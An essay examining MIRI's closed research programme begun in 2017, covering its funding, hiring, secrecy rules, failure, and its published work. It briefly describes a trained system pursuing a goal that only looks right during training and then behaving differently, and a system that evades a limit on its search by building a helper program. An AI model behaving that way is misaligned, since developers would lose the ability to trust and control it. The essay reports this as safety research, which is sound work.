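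The admission supports Pace on a different point. In its annual report for 2019, MIRI had suggested that progress was slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought differences in what organisations say about themselves mainly reflect how prone each is to salesmanship. Pace found it informative, and would have been more suspicious if Soares had written that everything was going great and nobody should worry. Without such reports, he wrote, he would have faced "a massive chance of being unpleasantly blindsided" after about five years by the news that MIRI had slowly realised its research was doomed.

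Pace's argument was stronger. Larks's point is a good reason not to compare MIRI's modesty with another group's confidence, but a much weaker reason to ignore a change in what the same people say from one year to the next, since their temperament stays roughly the same. The 2020 report was also about as plain as such reports get. It counts against the darker explanations on Larks's list, because people who are hiding misconduct, or who mainly enjoy having secrets, don't usually announce that their secret work produced little.

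Still, candid reports help less than Pace hoped. "Slower than expected" describes most research projects, including many that go on to succeed, so the 2019 remark was only a weak warning. A closed group's reports are also much more believable when the news is bad. MIRI's leaders had no reason to invent a failure, so outsiders could believe them. If they had announced a great success and kept the details private, Larks would have been right to ask for evidence, so a closed group can't gain much credit without sharing its work.

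Larks was willing to accept private evidence. In 2021 he gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers. He considered the fund's public disclosure weak that year, but donated because the information it had shared with him privately was adequate.

### The largest funder

Larks was a small donor and could simply stop giving. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had far more money at stake, and its first decisions show that MIRI was hard to judge even when its work was public. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought that the agent foundations agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. They agreed that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if deep learning,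 the method behind most modern AI, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values, and partly because its research might improve.

Outside readers also disagreed about the quality of the papers. One who knew mathematics PhD students at Oxford found it plausible that MIRI's output matched the work of some of the most talented ones, and thought Open Philanthropy had implied a much lower standard.

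Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Highly reliable agent design was the part of agent foundations that sought a theory of how an agent should reason and decide, including when it is uncertain about mathematics or about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Dewey gave this work around a 10% chance of being very helpful, but stressed that he didn't regard his assessment as the final word.

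Research with a 10% chance of success can be worth funding if the benefit is large enough and nobody else is trying it. In a discussion of the assessment *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a reader quoted an argument for treating AI safety research like a portfolio. On this view, MIRI's work was controversial, but it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, so funding it covered a possibility that would otherwise be neglected.

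Open Philanthropy took a similar view in October 2017, when it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its main stated reason was a single very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It said that it wouldn't normally make such a grant because of one review, and its advisers' combined opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI, because it had made other grants in AI safety by then.

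By that time MIRI had been running its private programme for about half a year. The money was for general support, and MIRI expected to spend it mostly on salaries, including those of research engineers the new programme needed. But the evidence for the grant came from agent foundations. No outside reviewer had vouched for MIRI's ability to find a new basis for building AI systems, which is quite different from proving theorems about logical uncertainty. Skill in one line of research is still some evidence of skill in another, especially when the same people lead both.

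| Award | Amount for general support | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | MIRI's early work on the problem and its potential to improve, despite strong reservations |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One expert's very positive review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, including a later addition | Much the same pros and cons as before; a committee set the sum |
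| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Much the same pros and cons as before; a committee set the sum |

Open Philanthropy gave less explanation for its grants as they grew larger. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it referred readers to its earlier accounts of the pros and cons and explained that the amount came from the "aggregated judgments" of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. It used almost the same words for the 2020 grant. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a lower figure of $6,243,750 for that award in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). With either figure, about 70% of the money in the table came after MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research.

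Open Philanthropy didn't say when it explained these two grants whether anyone on the committee had read the unpublished work. If some members had, this was close to the arrangement Larks wanted, in which large donors examine the private research, except that the members didn't tell smaller donors what they had found. If none had, the committee was relying on MIRI's people and its older papers, much as Pace did. A small donor who took the grants as a sign that the closed research was going well couldn't know whether anyone on the committee had read it. The largest grant came ten months before MIRI reported the failure, though that grant also supported agent foundations and MIRI's other activities.

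## What the unpublished programme produced

MIRI has apparently never published a technical result from the 2017 programme. Outsiders know about it mostly from recruiting posts, appeals to donors and remarks by staff. These make it fairly clear what MIRI hoped to build, but contain hardly anything about what it found.

### An alternative to gradient descent

The programme grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work around 2015, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions would prove fruitful. In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) grouped the new research under three themes.

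The programme's most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that could replace gradient descent, the method by which developers train nearly all modern AI systems. These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers. Developers measure how badly the network does on some examples, calculate whether raising or lowering each number slightly would reduce the error, and move all the numbers a small step in the better direction. If θ stands for the numbers and L(θ) for the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here ∇L(θ), the gradient, is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After many steps the network does the task well. The method needs little more than a measurable error, so it works for images, language and games. But nobody decides what the numbers come to represent,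 and developers end up with a working system without being able to explain how it works.

MIRI wanted a method as general as machine learning that also let people see what a system was doing and aim it at a goal. The method could be slower or less convenient than machine learning. The hard part is making it general. An ordinary sorting program, for example, is perfectly transparent but can only sort. Soares acknowledged that many ways of attempting this are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" but thought that MIRI's own approach had a chance.

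Another theme was working out which parts of thinking can be transparent *as* thinking. Early AI researchers wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand. These programs were readable but coped badly with the messiness of the real world. In a neural network, meaning is spread over many numbers, few of which stand for anything on their own. MIRI hoped to make some of a system's reasoning readable without going back to handwritten rules. Soares didn't say which parts of thinking he had in mind.

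MIRI also planned experiments on alignment problems deeper than those previously studied in software. Soares didn't name these problems, but he told potential recruits that the work might help show whether it is possible to cap the optimisation inside an optimiser without leaving a loophole. Suppose an engineer wants a system to look for good plans but not to search too hard, because the most extreme plans tend to be dangerous. The engineer can easily write a limit on the search, but the system might stay within it by building a helper program to do the rest of the searching, which a simple limit wouldn't count.

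MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like programs to resemble mathematics. Before a Haskell program runs, the computer checks that its parts have compatible types, which are labels such as "number" or "list of words". Type theory is the mathematics behind these checks. In the stronger systems that MIRI wanted applicants to know, a type can express a fact about a program, for example that it always returns a sorted list, and a program that passes the check is certain to have that property. But the guarantee covers only what somebody has stated precisely, and MIRI thought nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

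MIRI's best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, who joined in late 2018. MIRI introduced him as a prolific Haskell developer who had popularised lenses, a tool for accessing parts of a larger data structure. He wanted to create programming languages that are both highly reliable and highly efficient. At MIRI he mostly removed obstacles in the research surrounding its projects, and sometimes helped with a closed project close to his expertise. Some of the work he wanted to do needed more outside feedback than he could get in closed research. MIRI (2019) told donors that he had given its engineering projects "some amount of practical grounding".

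At first, even MIRI's own researchers could know little about the programme. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many researchers had secret projects, about which she "learned almost nothing". MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, and to talk instead to an executive who could put people with similar projects in touch. This rule may not have lasted, since by late 2018 Soares was presenting the freedom to share insights inside the institute as one of the policy's main benefits.

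### Money and people

Agent foundations research had depended on a rare kind of mathematician. Soares believed that every good engineer who joined would speed up the new work, so at the end of 2017 MIRI announced a goal of adding about ten research staff within two years.

| Year | MIRI's total spending | Research staff at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | About 11 |
| 2018 | Just over $3.75 million | About 14 |
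| 2019 | About $6 million | 19, with one more due in February |
| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million | No total given; some staff were leaving |

The staff figures for 2017 and 2018 are estimates, calculated by subtracting MIRI's reported growth from its 2019 total. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight people, close to its goal, and it expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

The programme cost well under the roughly $17 million that MIRI spent from 2018 to 2020. That total also covered agent foundations, workshops, interns, about $300,000 for a new office in 2018, and moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. MIRI did not say how much of its budget went to the programme, but it called the programme its largest focus in those years, so the cost was probably at least several million dollars.

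Engineers proved harder to find than MIRI had expected. In November 2018, Buck Shlegeris, who divided his time between the closed research and recruiting, predicted that MIRI would probably hire about ten engineers over the next year. A year later, he said it had hired around five. He had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier, because small differences in competence made large differences in output in its kind of work. The work involved "pretty abstract computer science", and the code relied on abstractions that made some programmers faster and left others struggling. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to understand the whole project to decide for themselves what to work on.

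Shlegeris's experience partly undercuts Soares's claim that MIRI could now efficiently turn the work of engineers "from a variety of backgrounds" into research progress. If only unusually able and independent people could contribute, the programme had some of the same bottleneck as agent foundations. But the research itself did not cause all of the shortfall. Shlegeris thought MIRI might have been able to use engineers who were excellent in other ways if it had had more managers. He also noted that MIRI often tried people out as interns before offering them a job, which delayed hiring.

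### From excitement to failure

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research "to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually open up ways to attack every basic problem in aligning an AGI that performs limited tasks. He also found it easier to tell what to do next in the new research than in agent foundations, because it seemed to "give out its own guideposts".

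Six months later, MIRI described its progress in 2018 as "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but also significantly slower than it would have liked. It attributed the slow pace partly to the usual difficulties of developing software.

By December 2019 Soares was disappointed with the results, though not yet with the direction. In MIRI's appeal to donors that month, he reported that progress had been slower than expected but that he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck on something, study the difficulty for hours, and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. He gave the imagined example of noticing that order theory (the mathematics of relations such as "is less than" or "is part of") was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had hoped that enough of these insights would lead to exciting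 results on the main obstacles in alignment. So far he had spent the time clearing up his own confusions and repairing his frameworks, but he still expected such results "reasonably soon".

That was the nearest MIRI came to publishing a forecast for the programme, and within a year Soares had lost hope in the work. His weekly sense of progress was weak evidence that the programme would succeed, because someone working within a mistaken framework can also clear up a confusion every week, including confusions the framework created. The lack of exciting results was also weak evidence that it would fail, since, as Soares pointed out, years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. So in 2019 the programme might have looked much the same to the people working on it whether or not it was going to work.

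In December 2020, MIRI (2020) reported that the programme had made limited progress and that Soares and Yudkowsky were moving their main efforts elsewhere. Soares described the research he had been most excited about as an attempt to develop practical foundations for "alignable AI" without relying on gradient descent. He was unsure whether the attempt had failed because of "implementation failures on our part", "the inherent difficulty of the domain" or "flaws in the underlying theory", and didn't say which he thought most likely.

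The answer matters to anyone who might try again, because a better team could start from the same theory if MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, but would only discover the problem sooner if the theory was wrong. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the research, while others moved on to different experiments or left MIRI.

The pandemic may have affected when MIRI gave up on its 2017 programme. Many of its researchers spent 2020 living and working together in fairly rural places, and MIRI reported that they got feedback faster, put more effort into experiments that bore on their main uncertainties, and changed course more often as a result. It said the biggest of these changes was the move away from the 2017 programme. The programme could therefore have been in trouble for some time before anyone recognised it.

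Abram Demski, who worked mainly on agent foundations, left MIRI in 2024 when it closed that team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research and that he had the impression this slows it significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". His impression is worth taking seriously because he had years of experience of MIRI's private work, but he was describing secretive research in general and didn't say how much of the 2017 programme he had seen.

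### What MIRI published meanwhile

MIRI's public research did noticeably better over the same years, at least in the opinion of other researchers. Its biggest publication of 2018 was *Embedded Agency*, the illustrated explanation that finally helped Ben Pace understand MIRI's work. In it, Demski and Scott Garrabrant presented the whole agent foundations agenda as several views of one problem, that nobody knows how to describe good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent has to model a world bigger than itself and make decisions while being part of what it models. It may need to trust a more capable successor with tasks, and it has to keep its own parts from working against each other.

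*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) addressed the last of these problems. Training is a search for a system that scores well, and the system it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. That goal only has to produce good behaviour during training, so it may differ from the one the developers intended and lead to different behaviour afterwards. MIRI was "extremely happy" with the research and discussion that followed elsewhere. Most of the credit for writing the paper belongs to people outside MIRI's permanent staff. Of the five authors, Garrabrant was a MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger was an intern, and the other three were outside collaborators.

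MIRI picked out Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as one of the two most interesting pieces of public work for 2020. Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. A frame lists some choices an agent could make, some ways the rest of the world could be, and what happens for each combination. The same situation can be divided into agent and environment in many ways, and the mathematics describes how these divisions relate, including when one agent is part of another.

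The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. A standard Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which an agent much smaller than its world can't count on. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only some aspects of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case in everything they leave open.

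During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that are now foundational to discussions of agency in AI. This was a personal opinion given to potential donors who had asked why they should fund MIRI, so it isn't an independent assessment. Still, outsiders can read the team's papers and disagree, which they can't do for the 2017 programme.

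Hubinger's later work at MIRI is the closest thing to a test of openness within the institute. He joined its staff in late 2019, after an internship with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. He explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and MIRI had agreed his research agenda was "a reasonable exception" to the nondisclosure rule. His work would be public by default, and he would try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk. He wanted to collaborate with researchers at other institutions and believed this required sharing his research. In 2020 he published a long comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and several pieces on AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. He also mentored two newcomers to the field, who both published work that year.

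Hubinger was a productive researcher, but he would probably have been one under most arrangements. He arrived with an agenda he had already developed in public, and he wrote that joining MIRI represented no substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. He had chosen MIRI as the most convenient place to continue. His exemption therefore shows that MIRI was willing to bend its rule for someone who asked, but it is little evidence of what Soares's team would have achieved if it had published its work.

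The broader comparison between MIRI's public and private research has similar problems. Garrabrant, Demski, Kosoy, interns and outside collaborators wrote most of the public research, while Soares and Yudkowsky led the private programme and engineers built much of it. The tasks differed even more than the people did. The public research aimed to describe problems well, which is easier than replacing the method behind modern AI, as the private programme tried to do.

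The standards of success were also very different. A paper like *Risks from Learned Optimization* succeeded if other researchers found it useful. Soares and Yudkowsky judged the unpublished programme by whether it still had a real chance of leading to aligned AGI in time. The public work hadn't met that standard either, since at the end of 2020 MIRI was still looking for a plan that might work. MIRI also chose which results to release, and warned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Readers may therefore have been comparing some of the best public results with the overall verdict on the unpublished programme.

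### The predictions for 2018

MIRI scored only the public part of its research in these years. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, published in March 2018, Garrabrant predicted progress in the four problem areas of *Embedded Agency* and in a fifth category for everything else. On his scale, 1 meant "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". MIRI published his scores in May 2019.

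| Area | Scores for 2015, 2016, 2017 | Predicted for 2018 | Score for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling a world that contains the agent | 5, 5, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Trusting a more capable agent | 3, 4, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts aligned | New category | 2 | 2 |
| Other | New category | 2 | 2 |

No area beat its prediction, and all three of the older areas had their lowest score in four years. Much of the fall could be due to secrecy rather than to agent foundations running out of ideas, since MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected. The earlier scores also covered some work that MIRI hadn't written up but expected to make public, while those for 2018 covered only published work. One of the better results written up in 2018 counted towards 2017, when a researcher had found it. The scores are good evidence that MIRI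 made less research public in 2018, but not of how the 2017 programme was going.

### The missing tiling paper

MIRI publicly connected only one specific result with the new programme, Soares's solution to the original tiling agents problem. The problem itself belonged to agent foundations, in the area concerned with trusting a more capable agent. That area scored only 1 for 2018, and the score might have been higher if Soares had written up his solution.

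In its fundraiser that year, MIRI (2018) called some recent agent foundations results relatively small compared with Soares's forthcoming paper and the paper that became *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Garrabrant based his ratings mainly on the most important result in each area, so publishing a larger result would probably have raised the score.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* came out in 2019, but the tiling paper apparently never did. MIRI left the paper out of its December 2019 list of major write-ups and didn't mention it when announcing the programme's failure a year later. MIRI did release a different tiling result, by Sam Eisenstat, and warned readers not to confuse the two. In 2024 Demski still described the search for tiling results as his main research programme.

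Soares said only that he was spending little time on papers, not that this one was dangerous, so this may be the clearest case in which MIRI's freedom from publication pressure kept a result from other researchers. The loss is hard to judge because nobody outside MIRI has been able to check the solution or find out how much of the problem it solved.

A technical account of the 2017 programme's failure might have helped others decide which of Soares's three explanations was right, and kept them from spending years on the same mistake. MIRI had argued in 2018 that holding results back would let it decide later what to release and to whom. Demski remembered a general idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what that would be.

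## Whether MIRI's researchers were free of outside pressure

What we can learn from the failure of the 2017 programme depends on how much publication pressure MIRI's staff had been under, and on whether another pressure replaced it. If they had hardly felt any pressure to publish, removing it should have changed little.

### Before the policy

MIRI's researchers didn't face a tenure deadline, which usually gives academics a few years to build a record of papers. In a question-and-answer session with supporters, MIRI (2016) described a research fellowship as a full-time permanent position, comparable to a faculty post. Only the more junior assistant fellows had fixed terms, of one or two years. Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in 2015 after deciding against a PhD, and chose it over a better-paid machine learning job at Google. Much of the group's work appeared as forum posts, which didn't need a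 referee's approval.

Soares also thought in longer periods than a group focused on journal publication would. In 2015 he named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant soon came up with logical induction, which Soares counted as serious progress on two of the five, maybe three.

Still, MIRI did feel some pressure to write. When a supporter asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, Soares said it had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. He thought it had been important to get the logical induction paper and a new machine learning agenda right, but that MIRI could have written less, and faster. He also regretted that communication errors in explaining the research to Open Philanthropy had "burned a lot of time". At the time, MIRI was prioritizing recruits who could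 write well and quickly.

MIRI also depended on money from outside donors who judged it. In its 2016 fundraiser, 251 donors gave $589,248 towards a goal of $750,000. Later gifts closed the gap, but Soares told supporters that MIRI was still fairly short of funds and that the next donations would strongly affect its hiring.

Rob Bensinger's advice to a reader with only college mathematics shows what earned MIRI credit. He suggested looking for many separate pieces of indirect evidence, such as a paper at a leading AI conference or the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's good opinion of logical induction. He also noted that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found some preliminary results unimpressive, and that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory in any significant way. MIRI kept working on decision theory anyway, which suggests that it wasn't choosing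 its problems to win approval.

The pressure seems to have taken up some of MIRI's time without much changing its direction. Bensinger guessed that MIRI spent about six hours on research for every hour on outreach. If it had dropped outreach completely, research time would have risen by about a sixth. His figure for research presumably included some of the time spent on papers, so the possible gain was larger, but MIRI would still have been working on the problems it had already chosen, only somewhat faster.

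The machine learning agenda is a partial exception. When a reader asked Taylor, who led it, why MIRI was moving into such a crowded field, she answered that the topics MIRI had picked were neglected. She added that machine learning systems are easy to think about because they are concrete, and that good early research could "seed" the field for others to build on. Critics of publication pressure worry about researchers choosing work for reasons like these, because it is easy or will have an audience. But MIRI also gave a reason unconnected with papers. It was assuming a rather pessimistic scenario, in which there might not be much time left before AGI.

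MIRI's researchers had enjoyed a good deal of freedom for years before 2018, so there was little pressure to lift, and MIRI is a weak test of whether lifting it speeds research up. Those earlier years also make MIRI a somewhat better test of whether freedom is enough for progress on hard problems than the dates of its policy suggest.

### What "closed" can mean

People use the word "closed" for at least three arrangements:

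- **No duty to publish.** Researchers may write up a result or leave it in a notebook, and their jobs don't depend on which they do.
- **No permission to publish freely.** Somebody else has to agree before a result goes out.
- **Limits on talk between colleagues.** Researchers may not discuss some of their work even with others in the same organisation.

Freedom from publication pressure means only that researchers have no duty to publish. An institute can offer it while letting everyone publish whatever they like, and MIRI came close to this when it told staff to worry less about the audience for their public work. The nondisclosure rule of 2018 went further by requiring researchers to ask for permission to publish. They could get it, as Hubinger did for his whole agenda.

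Losing permission to publish can create a new pressure. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris warned readers that he couldn't answer many questions about his technical work because it wasn't public. Someone in that position has less to show the next employer. An academic whose department dislikes a paper can send it to people elsewhere who may like it better, but the engineers on the 2017 programme couldn't do that, so they depended more on the good opinion of the few people who could see their work.

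*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a 2017 document, grades how well an AGI project handles various dangers. It calls this kind of secrecy *closure*. In one of the better cases it describes, colleagues understand that worrying about dangerous ideas isn't "a trick to get out of needing to write papers", as some people evidently might have suspected. For a project to count as adequate, its members also had to keep information from colleagues who didn't need it, so the document combines relief from writing papers with limits on what colleagues can tell each other.

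### Taylor's account of secrecy inside MIRI

The main evidence that MIRI itself limited talk between colleagues comes from Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She traced the secrecy to a change in beliefs about how soon human-level AI would arrive. At a conference in early 2017, she heard that a prominent researcher was persuading people it was 5 to 15 years away, and MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner. She wrote that the rule against asking about each other's work followed because such questions might force someone with a secret project to reveal that they had one.

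Taylor also recalled that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would be developed, on the grounds that a real conversation about the question would make AI arrive sooner. This limit on publishing applied to a forecast rather than a technical result.

She left in 2017, so her account covers the period leading up to the policy Soares announced in late 2018. She was writing four years after she left, as a severe critic of MIRI, but she also praised it and counted her work there on logical induction among the best research she had done.

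A former colleague who posts as orthonormal and was at MIRI for almost exactly the same period agreed that it had become secretive "to some extent". Soares and Yudkowsky had told the team that some things might have to stay secret, and applied basic precautions to ideas that might help build AGI as well as align it. Orthonormal remembered that the main worry was a race between DeepMind and OpenAI, more than how soon AGI would come. Orthonormal didn't remember anyone forbidding staff to know roughly what a colleague was doing, but said this memory might be faulty.

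Soares wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, and that orthonormal's version more or less matched his own memory. He felt Taylor had misunderstood him on some points. The example he discussed at length was about plans for using advanced AI safely. He didn't say whether the rule against asking had existed.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Researchers told not to ask could still have learned the broad outlines from a colleague who volunteered them or from an executive. MIRI may also have given the instruction to only some researchers. Some such rule probably existed in 2017, but it is much less clear how many people it covered or how strictly they followed it. Taylor and orthonormal both attributed the secrecy to fear of what AI might do, and neither described it as a way to spare researchers the burden of publishing.

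Several readers were shocked that an institute would keep secrets from its own researchers. One commenter replied that this is ordinary in classified work, where people with security clearances can discuss a project only with those who need to know, even within a small group, and sometimes can't admit that the project exists. Another commenter pointed out that such rules limit the damage when a trustworthy person slips up, so they don't imply distrust.

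Conjecture, an alignment company, made the same case with arithmetic when it published its own infohazard policy. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, and people's lapses are independent, then *n* people all keep it with probability *p*ⁿ. Thirty people who are each 95% reliable have only a 21% chance of keeping the secret. MIRI had about 11 research staff at the end of 2017, who would have had a 57% chance at the same reliability. Under the policy, Conjecture labelled every project secret, private or public, and shared the secret ones only with selected individuals.

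Taylor accepted that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, but objected that this rule protected almost nothing. It hid only who had recently started on a secret project, and anyone trying to work out technical ideas from that would do better to read AI papers. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying which one. When someone suggested that many researchers might have found it easier to keep quiet than to track what they could say, she answered that the rule had been mandatory.

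Taylor's argument is stronger, though she may have understated how much the rule hid. In a group of 11 whose interests everyone knew, learning who had a secret could hint at its subject. But the rule would have done the most harm in such a group, where colleagues are most of a researcher's audience. Military practice shows that organisations can function under such rules, but it is poor evidence that the rules suit a search for new concepts, in which nobody can say beforehand who needs to know what.

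If Taylor's memory is right, some MIRI researchers were less free to talk about their work in 2017 than an ordinary academic is, though this restriction had probably loosened by late 2018.

### Who judged the work instead

Without papers, Soares and Yudkowsky's judgment mattered most for the closed work, and the programme stopped being MIRI's main effort when they lost hope in it. Their standing was already high during Taylor's time at MIRI. Orthonormal recalled staff joking about how far the chance of success would fall if a bus hit a particular researcher. They usually agreed that losing Yudkowsky would hurt most, though losing a couple of the others together would be worse. MIRI also chose people partly by whether they shared its taste in research. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" and could now relax this somewhat, but still wanted people who were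 fairly close.

This influence had limits. A MIRI employee later wrote, with both men's approval, that individual researchers didn't need sign-off from either of them to choose a direction. MIRI (2024) reported that through 2021 and 2022 it continued smaller-scale support for the research begun in 2017, after both men had given up on it as their main work. But people can want approval they don't formally need. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a researcher on a later project asks Soares what else he would approve of.

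Wanting Soares and Yudkowsky's approval was unlikely to push researchers towards easy problems, because the two men thought the field was failing by avoiding hard ones and would have given little credit for an easy result. The more likely danger was that everyone would work on the problems the two considered hard, in ways they found promising. A researcher who believed the whole approach was wrong would have faced an awkward conversation with them and had no outside referee to appeal to. Taylor wrote that she had feared being marginalised for philosophical ideas that were too weird, though she thought alignment would require weird philosophy. This was one person's fear, and it predated the policy, but a ban on publishing does not remove that kind of pressure.

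MIRI also still raised money from donors. Four days after announcing the policy, MIRI (2018) opened a fundraiser that brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. The sum equaled about a quarter of MIRI's spending that year, which made these donors important, though less so than Open Philanthropy.

MIRI couldn't show donors the closed research. In its appeal, it described public results in agent foundations and forthcoming papers, and reported that it had added two research staff towards its goal of ten. If donors pushed anyone towards work that looks impressive, it was probably the people doing the public research, because the engineers on the 2017 programme had no visible output to improve. Donors may have affected that programme through hiring, which was one of the few signs of progress they could count. An institute that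 wants to look healthy has a reason to hire faster than its research needs. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and Shlegeris's decision to become pickier about engineers counts against it.

The remaining pressure came from MIRI's own forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. During 2016 and 2017, various people at MIRI moved their median estimates to between 2030 and 2040, which left them perhaps 13 to 24 years. Soares wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential". Daily life wasn't especially frantic, though. Taylor had no trouble with overfull calendars, and in 2016 MIRI's chief operating officer estimated the average work week at 40 to 50 hours, though some people worked 60 to 100 during busy periods.

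A deadline like this discourages slow work more than it discourages hard work. Someone who expects to have 15 years won't start on a theory that needs 40, however important it is. But the deadline is no reason to pursue easy results, because a paper that pleases reviewers is worth nothing if AI arrives before anyone can align it. The deadline can even favour long shots, such as the attempt to replace gradient descent.

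Expecting game-changing AI soon also makes researchers less patient. In 2016 one MIRI researcher, listing what would make him give up on the institute, said he would probably do something different if its research was moving too slowly and he expected game-changing AI soon enough. Soares and Yudkowsky reached a similar point in 2020, about three and a half years into the programme. A mathematician with a permanent post and no such beliefs could have carried on for another decade. MIRI's researchers didn't have to write papers, but their beliefs about AI still put them under time pressure.

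## Whether isolation or the difficulty of the problem explains the failure

When Soares announced the failure, he considered poor implementation, a hard domain and a flawed theory as possible causes, but didn't choose between them. A critic of secrecy would add isolation. The programme also ran for only about three and a half years before its leaders lost hope, so it may have had too little time. Each explanation implies that we should see different evidence.

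| Explanation | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Open groups do clearly better on similar problems, and outsiders quickly spot mistakes that insiders missed |
| A problem too hard for anyone so far | Able groups fall short whether or not they publish |
| A mistaken theory | Other people who start from the same theory also get stuck, and somebody eventually names the wrong assumption |
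| Poor execution | A better-run team gets further with the same ideas |
| Too little time | The work was still advancing when it stopped, and similar research elsewhere takes longer to pay off |

Isolation and the difficulty of the problem may both have contributed to the failure. A closed group may keep a mistaken theory for years because outsiders have no chance to object to it.

### A later team under Soares

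The most detailed inside account of closed research at MIRI is about a different project. Soares began mentoring a small team there in September 2022, almost two years after MIRI reported the failure of the 2017 programme. The team and its research question were both new, so its troubles can't show directly why the earlier programme failed. But Soares again guided the work and secrecy again restricted it, and this time the members described the effects publicly.

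Thomas Kwa, one of the three original members, gave the fullest description in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a written conversation from the autumn of 2023. The team set out to characterise what Soares calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. The work gradually became a search for basic insights into idealised goal-directed thinking. The team usually examined a problem for a few days to a few months, then dropped it after deciding it was intractable or not what they really wanted.

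Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what the team produced. He thought the project had generated too few concrete problems, which left the team with a "severe lack of feedback loops". Kwa felt that the team had learned very little from the directions it abandoned, whereas someone whose proof fails can usually find the faulty step.

Several of the causes Kwa named had nothing to do with secrecy. Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six, and Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought somebody was mistaken, and Kwa believed this had taught the team to voice less disagreement. The team was also inexperienced. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Some of their work concerned an older style of AI that reasons with explicit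 symbols, and Kwa thought they should have read more about what its modern successors had done.

Secrecy made things worse. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the people he was mentoring because he considered those ideas close to capabilities research. He reasoned that a team good enough to succeed could manage without the ideas, and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa wasn't sure that full access would have changed the outcome, but he thought it would have made success more likely.

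The other restriction was an "info bubble" around the project. Nobody could take Soares's ideas outside it without his approval, but members could share their own ideas as they saw fit. In practice they couldn't separate the two, because the project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing an insight, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it came from, and where those ideas came from. According to Kwa, this "really disincentivized us from sharing anything".

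In 2018 Soares defended nondisclosure by default partly because it let researchers put off deciding whether an idea was safe to publish. Kwa's team had a similar rule, which made deciding to share something so laborious that they mostly didn't try. The rule came from a fear that the MIRI mindset would spread among alignment researchers, reach OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this fear.

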